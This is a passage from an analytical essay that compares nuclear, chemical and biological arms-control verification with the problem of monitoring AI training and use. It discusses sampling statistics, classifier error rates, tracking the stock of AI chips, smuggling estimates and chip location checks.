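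After measuring a can, an inspector may close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a mark. If the seal is intact a year later, the inspector need not repeat the measurement. At a reprocessing plant, cameras cover the storage areas and radiation detectors watch the routes by which plutonium could leave. These instruments compensate for the weakness of the material balance because they do not depend on how much material the plant processes. Eight kilograms of plutonium passing through a door produce the same detector signal whether the plant processes 80 kg a year or 8,000.

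The IAEA's monitoring is a large operation. According to a video the agency showed at a conference in November 2026, in the previous year it verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images (described in Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026).

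Seals and cameras can only preserve what inspectors already know about the material, so if a camera fails or inspectors lose access, they have to measure it again. The agency has faced this problem in Iran since Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It estimated that Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which would contain more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a February report, said that the agency aims to check one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium every month, and that checks in Iran were overdue.

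Iran had told the agency earlier that month that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had warned Iran that it could not rule out that declared material had gone missing unless Iran provided declarations and access. The agency had a detailed earlier account of the stock but no current evidence to confirm it.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

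Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors visit its declared sites, including a nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The inspectors counted the reactor fuel there and found that it matched Iraq's accounts. During the 1980s Iraq was also building a secret programme to enrich uranium, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found the programme within months.

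Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, but routine inspections covered only agreed points at declared facilities. The error lay in this limited coverage rather than in the sampling or measurement. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it rarely did and had little information about where to look. Baker notes that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, although the states concerned abandoned their weapons programmes, or others discovered the programmes, before they produced a bomb. Iraq's defeat in war was part of the reason it did not produce one. Outsiders can therefore be too confident if their only evidence is a count that balances.

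In 1992 North Korea declared to the agency that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times, and US satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The agency asked for a special inspection in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency could tell from its measurements that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium it omitted.

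### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of how to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The IAEA's glossary divides the programme's proposals into those the agency could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new legal powers. The second group led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can choose whether to accept.

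Besides its nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol has to declare activities and sites such as uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can compare these declarations with one another and ask about inconsistencies, such as a state importing parts for enrichment machines but declaring no enrichment.

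The protocol also lets inspectors visit undeclared locations and investigate inconsistencies in a state's declarations, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, where tiny particles of uranium may reveal enrichment from years before. They have no right to search the whole country at will, and Baker observes that they also depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites.

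To decide where to look, the agency works out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, a state takes spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a secret location. Inspectors need not watch every step equally closely, since blocking one step would stop the whole route. But they do need some evidence about the secret location, which they can't get by accounting for the declared fuel.

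If the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activity anywhere in a state, it may draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This conclusion is a judgement based on the lack of such signs, not a measurement. The agency can then inspect some declared sites less intensively. For instance, checking spent fuel is less urgent if there is good reason to think the state has no secret plant to extract plutonium from it.

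The agency's annual statement for 2025, as reported in Sada El-Balad's Arabic news article *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, shows how much harder this conclusion is to reach. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, an average of about two for each place. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements and 138 of those also had Additional Protocols. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 138. For the other 63, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still assessing whether there were undeclared activities. Another 11 states still used the old small quantities protocol, and the agency drew no conclusion about them.

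The number of places to check is growing, but inspectors are not making more visits. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations for 2024. Even so, the civil nuclear industry is small enough for an agency to know most declared sites individually, unlike most dual-use industries.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

Factories make plastics, medicines and pesticides from many chemicals that a state could also use to make weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. Because the ban depends on purpose, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to check compliance using things inspectors can observe, such as quantities, equipment and records.

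The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to the risk they pose and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry uses in moderate amounts, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. States must declare plants that handle these chemicals above set amounts. They must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, because a flexible plant could switch to weapons production even if it handles no listed chemicals today.

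The OPCW regularly inspects the few Schedule 1 sites and the more important Schedule 2 plants. It chooses among the remaining plants by a weighted random draw. The weights reflect each plant's features and products, and also spread inspections among countries. Inspectors are therefore more likely to visit a plant with equipment that could easily make weapons than one that makes a simple product in a fixed process.

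In a typical year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections, or roughly one for every twenty of the about 5,000 plants that states had declared. Of those inspections, 169 were at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. More than 4,000 such plants were open to inspection, so about 4 per cent received a visit. If ten of 4,000 plants were making weapons and every plant were equally likely to be chosen, inspectors would have about a 35 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten in a year. If only one plant were making weapons, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

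The convention also caps inspections so that countries with large chemical industries do not receive too many. Each year, a country's Schedule 3 plants and plants that make unlisted chemicals can together receive no more than three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites of these kinds, up to a maximum of 20. The cap makes inspections more acceptable to industry, but it means that the biggest chemical industries are checked at the lowest rate. A country with 40 sites could receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites could receive only 20, or one for every 50.

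Inspectors give one of these plants five days' notice and normally stay for a day. They tour the equipment, read production records and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 production. Five days may be enough to remove some evidence, but rebuilding a production line or altering years of records is harder. When inspectors analyse samples, they can use software that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals. The company can then show that a sample contains no nerve agent without revealing the recipe for its product.

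Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention can establish whether a plant is doing what it declared, and the possibility of a visit gives other plants a reason to keep accurate records. They are weak evidence that no plant anywhere is making weapons, because inspectors visit few plants and a secret plant would not be on the list of declared sites. To address this, the convention allows one member to demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because an accusation would do political damage and a failed search would embarrass the accuser.

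Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries removed and destroyed, but OPCW staff repeatedly found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. OPCW investigators later concluded from samples, witnesses and other evidence of the attacks that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. Routine visits to declared factories would have been very unlikely to uncover the weapons.

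### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no equivalent of the IAEA or the OPCW. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it, yet went on to run a very large secret biological weapons programme, partly through an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. Russia acknowledged violations in 1992. Members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, and by early 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

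The text used several methods from chemical and nuclear inspection. States would have declared their most relevant facilities, such as biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly selected declared facilities and asked states to clarify doubtful declarations. Any member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious facility or outbreak.

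There was much less for such an organisation to measure in biology. A laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a tiny sample, so there is no useful equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, and the amounts entering and leaving a site need not match. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can clean it between uses. Many more hospitals, universities and companies handle dangerous microbes than handle plutonium. Even if the equipment and organisms at a site match what the state declared, an inspector may still not know what the work is for.

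In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes to the text would not solve its problems. American officials argued that the protocol would do little to deter or detect a violator, because visits to declared sites would not uncover a hidden programme. They also argued that visits would endanger defence secrets and companies' confidential information. The American pharmaceutical industry had pressed for tight limits on access. Supporters, including European governments, expected the protocol to deter some states, make false declarations riskier and give members a regular way to raise doubts, though they did not claim that it would catch every violation.

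Both sides had a point, because they were judging the protocol by different standards. Under it, inspectors could have checked whether declared laboratories described their work accurately, but they could not have shown that no secret weapons programme existed. The United States also objected because it had large biological defence and drug industries, and therefore more secrets to expose than most members. Other countries had reservations too. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken the export controls that richer states applied to biological equipment, and Russia wanted narrower definitions that would have limited what inspectors could question.

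Negotiations could not usefully continue without the United States. At a conference of the convention's members in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The other members did not agree, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it met again, members settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects, such as national laws and laboratory security, and did not resume work on the protocol.

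## Why widespread AI use is harder to monitor

The biological weapons protocol ran into two problems. Permitted and forbidden work looked alike, and close inspection would have exposed the secrets of legitimate industry. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, builds a general theory of arms control on these two problems. It tries to explain why governments have managed to limit missiles and warships but not drones and cyber weapons, even though almost every military technology has some civilian use.

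### Distinguishability and integration

Technologies can be scored on two scales. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military version looks different, whether it is developed separately, whether it is kept in different places, and how long it takes to convert one version into the other. A battleship, for example, is easy to tell from a cargo vessel. If the two versions look alike, a government needs closer inspection to detect cheating.

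Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high if the technology is cheap and has many uses. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian use separately because they can differ. Armies use artillery for many purposes, for example, while civilians use it for little except avalanche control. If a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one use of it will also learn about many other things.

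Arms control is most likely to work for technologies that are easy to distinguish and have few uses. If a technology is hard to distinguish but has few uses, as with nuclear material, states need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them. Warships and aircraft have many uses but are easy to distinguish, so states can check them from a distance or restrict where inspectors go. Arms control is hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, because the intrusive inspections it needs would expose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

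Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos at isolated sites, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence attributed the change to the rockets themselves, while other scholars credit better satellites.

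A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1970s both the United States and the Soviet Union were building such craft. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information disclosed through cooperative monitoring could create an unacceptable risk.

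Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies, counting some more than once because they changed position, for 29 cases in all. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification. This fits the theory, but five cases are few, and in the motor vehicle case the data contain no sign that governments ever considered a limit. The scores also leave room for judgement. Chemical and biological technology since the 1950s have the same integration scores, low for the military and high for civilians, yet only the biological case is in the dead zone.

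Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Signs of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code, and states would refuse to reveal that code because their other weapons and products use the same methods. They call the obstacles insurmountable. But their data leave out technologies that support weapons without being weapons themselves, such as microprocessors, electricity and communications, and AI resembles these at least as much as it resembles a missile. Their forecast for AI therefore extends the theory beyond the cases they tested.

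### Where training and use fall on the scales

Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as a single technology, but training and use score differently under their scheme, and a rule could cover one without the other. The table extends the scheme by scoring training and use separately, and includes silos and fermenters for comparison.

| | Can an outsider recognise the forbidden activity? | How widespread is the technology? | What the theory implies |
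|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes, by satellite since about 1970 | Few uses | Limits that states can verify |
| Fermenters | Rarely, because the same vessel serves both purposes | Few military uses, very many civilian ones | A ban without verification |
| Training the largest AI models | Only in part: the data centre is visible, the computation is not | Few developers, but shared data centres | Intrusive inspection, which states might accept |
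| Using AI models | Rarely, because permitted and forbidden requests can be identical | Very many uses in armed forces and the economy | Dead zone |

A rule on training could apply to every training run above a certain size, whether the model was military or civilian, so an inspector would need to recognise only that a run was large. Few organisations can afford such runs. This makes training more like the nuclear industry than Vaynman and Volpe's forecast suggests, although a data centre that trains models may also hold the work of thousands of unrelated customers.

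AI use scores badly on every part of both scales. It has no distinctive shape or location. A model that summarises supply contracts in one request can summarise intelligence reports in the next, so converting it from civilian to military use takes no time. Each extra use costs very little, and armed forces and insurance companies buy many of the same services.

### Why closer inspection may not help

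Letting inspectors see more is an obvious answer to poor visibility. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to work out when this is possible. In the model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not succeeded. The model assumes that success becomes obvious to everyone, so the chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ).

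The state also weighs what it could gain and lose. Let S be the benefit that the deal creates for the two sides together, which limits how much the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be how much better off the state would be if it armed successfully than if the other side caught and punished it, and k the cost of trying. If we ignore the lower value that the model gives to future benefits, the state can be trusted to comply when

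[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 10, λ is 0.1, G is 50 and k is 1. The right-hand side is then 4, so monitors must detect at least a third of attempts. A larger prize (G) or faster arming (λ) raises that minimum. It is 56 per cent if G rises to 70, and 59 per cent if G stays at 50 but λ rises to 0.15.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because past some level of openness, inspectors would learn so much that their government would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. If that happened once inspections detected more than half of attempts, the two states could agree when they needed to detect a third of attempts but not when they needed to detect 56 per cent. Coe and Vaynman also show that without this transparency-security trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open itself to enough monitoring.

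Iraq shows how the trade-off can mislead outsiders. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes, so they were not reassured by the lack of evidence. Similarly, a government might refuse to open its records of AI use even if it had nothing forbidden to hide.

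Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in this case, as well as in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, though the trade-off explains only part of that spending. Politics also matters, and Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

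The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must look at. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Making the weapon is a smaller, quicker job that a state could do at any of many military bases and disguise as a test of ordinary explosives. Verifying a ban on that step would require more inspections in more sensitive places. Training and using an AI model differ in much the same way. A defence ministry's requests to a model could reveal which targets its analysts are studying and which spare parts its units lack, and even a daily count of the requests might show that an operation was coming.

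Harack and colleagues reply that the pessimists overlooked a way to avoid the trade-off. Computers can in principle check secret data and report only whether its owner has followed a rule. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such methods would let monitors detect more violations without learning more secrets. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make these methods practical for data centres. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

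### Four difficulties of governing deployment

Harack and colleagues consider AI deployment generally harder to regulate than development, for four reasons. One is that people use models for different purposes, in different places and on different equipment. The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it. They give the example of searching for weaknesses in computer systems, which a defender may do to repair them and an attacker to break in.

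Suppose a hospital hires a security consultant to test its network, and she asks an AI model to find a flaw in the login software. A criminal who wants to hold the hospital's files to ransom pastes in the same code and asks the same question. The records of the two exchanges, including the answers, match word for word. Only the consultant's contract with the hospital distinguishes them, and the AI company never sees it. The company could ask customers to prove who they are and give this kind of help only to approved consultants. An inspector would then have to check the approvals, and an approved consultant could still turn to crime.

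Privacy also makes the use of AI harder to monitor than its training. An inspector needs access to only one company's secrets to verify how a developer trained a model, but may need medical questions, legal advice, unpublished research and military plans from a very large number of people and organisations to verify how the model is used. Most of them never agreed to an inspection.

Harack and colleagues warn that even a small amount of AI use could enable somebody to create a biological or cyber weapon, so monitors would have to examine a large proportion of all use closely. Nuclear inspectors had the advantage that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, whereas there is no known number of AI requests below which a user is harmless. A careful violator can also split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several accounts, so that no single record shows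 a violation.

The last difficulty is that checking records is slow. Before relying on a record, an inspector has to confirm that it is genuine and that the declared model produced the answer, and most existing techniques for this take many times longer than producing the answer did. If a check took ten times the computation of the original request, checking every request would require ten more data centres for every one in use.

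The four difficulties affect some rules more than others. Monitors could check a limit on the share of research done by AI by examining a small part of the work, because they would not need to catch one rare request. Checking a requirement for human review depends heavily on context, because the record must show what the reviewer knew. A ban on using AI to design pathogens faces all four difficulties. Monitors would have to examine most AI use because even a small amount can cause harm, but slow checks would make this expensive and privacy concerns would make it hard to accept.

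### What an inspector would count

AI use has no agreed unit of measurement, whereas arms-control negotiators agreed on what a missile was, even though they argued over how many warheads to attribute to each one. A monitor of AI use could count users, hours, conversations, requests, completed tasks or tokens, which are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write.

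Which of two companies uses AI more can depend on whether we count requests or tokens. Suppose an insurance company has 1,000 employees who each ask a chatbot ten questions a day, at 500 tokens a question. A software company has ten engineers who each give a coding agent five jobs a day, at two million tokens a job. The insurer makes 10,000 requests a day and the software company makes 50, so the insurer uses AI 200 times as much by requests. But the software company uses 100 million tokens a day and the insurer uses five million, so the software company uses AI 20 times as much by tokens.

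Tokens and chip-hours are easier to meter than tasks, but they measure effort rather than importance. A short answer that approves an air strike matters more than a million tokens of draft advertising. The amount of work a token represents also changes as developers release new models, because a better model may do the same job with fewer tokens. A limit that was strict one year could therefore be loose the next. Any unit also gives people an incentive to game it. If a rule counted requests, for example, users could pack more work into each one.

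The nuclear industry can use grams of plutonium as a common unit because they relate directly to bombs. For AI use, negotiators would probably need a different unit for each rule, based on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A research ceiling might be set in completed experiments, and a military limit in proposed targets. Neither figure would help much in calculating the other or a country's total AI use.

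### How much of the problem is scale

As with the cans of plutonium, the sample needed to find a violation in AI records depends mainly on how rare violations are. If one record in 100 breaks a rule, a random sample of about 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation, whether the provider holds a million records or a billion. The enormous number of requests people send to AI models therefore does not by itself make monitoring impossible.

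Sampling works well for checking claims about practice. If an army says that officers review AI-proposed targets, and an inspector finds no failures in 300 random cases, the true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. However, the inspector must be able to recognise a failure. If the inspector can detect only half of the failures from the logs, the sample must be twice as large to support the same conclusion.

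Estimating totals also takes little data. To estimate the share of conversations about computer programming to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst needs a sample of about 9,600 conversations. Estimating a total in tokens would take a larger sample, because a few very long tasks may account for most of the computation and a small sample could miss them.

Rare violations are much harder to detect. If one conversation in a million breaks a ban, inspectors need to read about three million to have the same 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. This is still feasible. At one minute each, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 28 people. But if the inspectors found nothing, they could conclude only that violations were probably rarer than one in a million. A billion conversations could still contain nearly 1,000 violations, any of which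 might be serious.

Catching every violation among a billion AI conversations would require checking all of them, which would take human readers more than 9,000 working years. A company would instead use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into suspicious and innocent ones. Suppose 1,000 of the conversations contain violations, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent conversations. It would flag 900 real violations and about a million innocent conversations, so only about one in every 1,100 flagged conversations would contain a violation.

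A second check would help. If another classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the remaining innocent conversations and caught 90 per cent of the remaining violations, about 10,000 false alarms and 810 real cases would be left, which a team of investigators could handle. The two stages together would miss 190 of the 1,000 violations. These figures assume that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both would tend to confuse a vaccine researcher with somebody planning an attack.

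That result might be good enough for a rule against fraud, where stopping four cases in five would prevent much of the damage, but it would not support a claim that nobody had used AI to design a pathogen. Scale alone is therefore a manageable obstacle. The rarity of violations is a more serious one, especially when monitors need to show that none occurred.

All these calculations assume a complete sampling frame, which is a list of all the use to be sampled. A large AI company may have one for its own service, but no one has a list that also covers open-weight models on private computers, models that firms run on their own servers, and systems inside intelligence agencies. Analysts can still estimate total use within a margin of error if other evidence shows that the list covers, for example, between 80 and 90 per cent of it, but not if the size of the gap is unknown.

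Gaps in monitoring matter far more when the claim is that something isn't happening, because violators can choose to work in those gaps. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid an AI service that keeps records and download an open model instead. Iraq likewise kept its enrichment programme away from the places that inspectors checked.

### Arguments over the nuclear model

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about large systems. They point out that cryptography already lets computers verify one another across the internet, and they think similar methods could automatically check computation on millions of AI chips, far more than human inspectors could examine. They also reject the comparison with cyber weapons, because someone can write a cyber weapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment, whereas training even a moderately important AI system cost at least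 tens of millions of dollars when they wrote.

The internet example is a fair answer to the claim that large numbers alone make verification impossible. The cost comparison is weaker for AI use because it concerns the cost of training a model, which someone who downloads a finished model does not pay. Harack and colleagues accept that their main methods for checking use prove nothing about computers outside the scheme. Their case is therefore strongest for rules that bind known data centres, such as a requirement to run only tested models.

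Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American scholars of military technology, reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model for governing AI. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology with many uses, most of them unrelated to weapons. The non-proliferation system controls a scarce material that a fairly small industry handles, whereas companies and individuals can copy a published AI model at almost no cost, and governments want most of them to use it. This is a strong objection to any plan to restrict AI use to a small group of approved countries or firms. It is a weaker objection to borrowing particular techniques, such as random sampling, which works equally well on plutonium cans and hospital records if inspectors have a list to sample from.

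The Knight essay "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects to the aim as well as the method. It favours resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, over restricting who has powerful AI. For instance, software companies could repair weaknesses faster, and firms that make DNA to order could screen what customers ask for. Such defences work whether or not anyone knows that an attacker used AI, so they don't require monitoring its use. They also avoid giving governments or a few companies the power to watch everyone's requests.

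Vaynman and Volpe think limits on AI capabilities are unverifiable, so they suggest that states concentrate on managing behaviour and watch for the effects of actions. They concede that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be acceptable for a cyber attack on a company, which leaves evidence with the victim and usually permits recovery, but it is a poor answer to an engineered epidemic. Watching for effects would not help with a research ceiling either, because a laboratory that broke one might show no outward sign until it had a much more capable model.

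A government that still wants to verify use cannot solve the problems one at a time. Daley argues that easing one verification problem can worsen another, and this applies to AI use in several ways. If a law made providers keep every conversation for five years, auditors would have a better list to sample, but spies and thieves would have much more to steal. If providers set their classifiers to catch more violations, they would flag more innocent people. Strict checks on the main commercial services could push the users whom inspectors most want to find towards open models on private machines, where there are no records to inspect.

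## Counting chips and reporting computing power

Every request to an AI model runs on a chip, whether in a commercial service or on a private machine. Somebody has to make, sell, house and power that chip, so chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the missiles that arms inspectors count. Inspectors who counted chips could estimate the maximum amount of AI a country could run, and they might discover that a large amount of computing power was missing. They could not learn from the count what anyone used AI for.

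Advanced AI chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of these chips, whichever firm designs them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that each chip needs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips are also valuable enough for their owners to keep track of them. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022.

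### The world's stock of chips

Adding up different chips requires a common unit, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition, and 8-bit numbers are a low-precision format that AI models commonly use. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

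The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Estimates of the chips' combined computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, are similar. The Stanford AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, gives 17.1 million for early 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, or a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The stock's total 8-bit capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate it would have passed 30 million H100-equivalents by then.

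These are estimates from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage, and most of the component figures could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia discloses the most about its sales. Amazon discloses much less, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from two large data centres with an estimated 1.3 million Amazon chips and assumes these are perhaps half of all chips of that type. Figures for China are even less reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the known capacity of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only some of them.

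Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An inspector with access to these five companies' records could therefore account for most of the known stock. The largest data centres each hold a noticeable share of it. One that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100 chips when Epoch AI ranked it as the largest. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, first. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

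### From the factory to the data centre

Inspectors could start at the factory with a calculation like the material balance used in nuclear inspections. TSMC's records would show how many chips it made, and the memory companies' records would provide a check. Nvidia's B200 chip, for example, contains eight stacks of memory. If memory makers had shipped eight million stacks for it, about a million chips should exist, allowing for breakages and unused stock. A manufacturer hiding a tenth of its output would need its memory suppliers to falsify their records too.

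This check would not cover Huawei, whose chips come from a separate supply chain and made up about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. An international count would need China to open the records of the factories that make Huawei's chips.

Chips become harder to track after they leave the factory. The designer may sell them to a server assembler, which sells the servers to a cloud company or a reseller, and smugglers can enter the chain at each sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and efforts to evade those controls are the best available evidence of how well anyone can track chips.

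Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Indictments and press investigations contain specific allegations about nearly 300,000. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so the estimate assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of it, and allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals, gives a similar total. This lends the estimate some support, although the two methods use some of the same cases.

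One of those cases illustrates a chip balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the servers at the company's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, but some could have been in storage or awaiting installation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. In another case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that had no room to store or use so many. Comparing that company's orders with its electricity supply might have raised suspicion earlier.

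IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a think-tank report, proposes a chip registry. Each owner could record the serial number and location of every chip and report each sale or move, much as the parties to New START did for missiles. Inspectors could then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. A few hundred checks would be enough to detect whether a large share of registered chips were missing, but they would not find chips that had never been registered. At the start, that would include all of the millions already sold.

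Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose finding existing chips through a combination of sales records, mandatory reports, electricity monitoring, intelligence, challenge inspections and whistleblower tips. Visits alone may not be enough. When a Chinese appliance company ordered $120 million worth of chips, the order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the site, yet Epoch AI counts those 2,400 chips among the ones that brokers allegedly smuggled. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report such schemes, though it still needed House approval when Senator Warner's office (2026) announced the vote in May.

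### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would let a government or manufacturer test a registry's entries without sending anyone to the site. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives five milliseconds after the server sends its message must have come from within 500 kilometres of the server.

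If the server is in Singapore, a chip moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, can't reply through fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. He could cheat by extracting the chip's key and putting it in another device near the server, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key. A chip that hasn't been moved may also seem further away than it is if its network is slow. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that the method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s.

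The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. The Senate version would give companies 180 days to add the checks and require them to report any chip diverted or tampered with (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. In July, a news report circulated by Senator Banks's office (2026) said the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page lists votes by the full House and Senate as pending.

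Critics such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warn that the checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. The risk depends on the design, because a function that only signs replies is less dangerous than one that lets an outsider shut the chip down. The bill would also leave most chips uncounted. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where no export rule applies.

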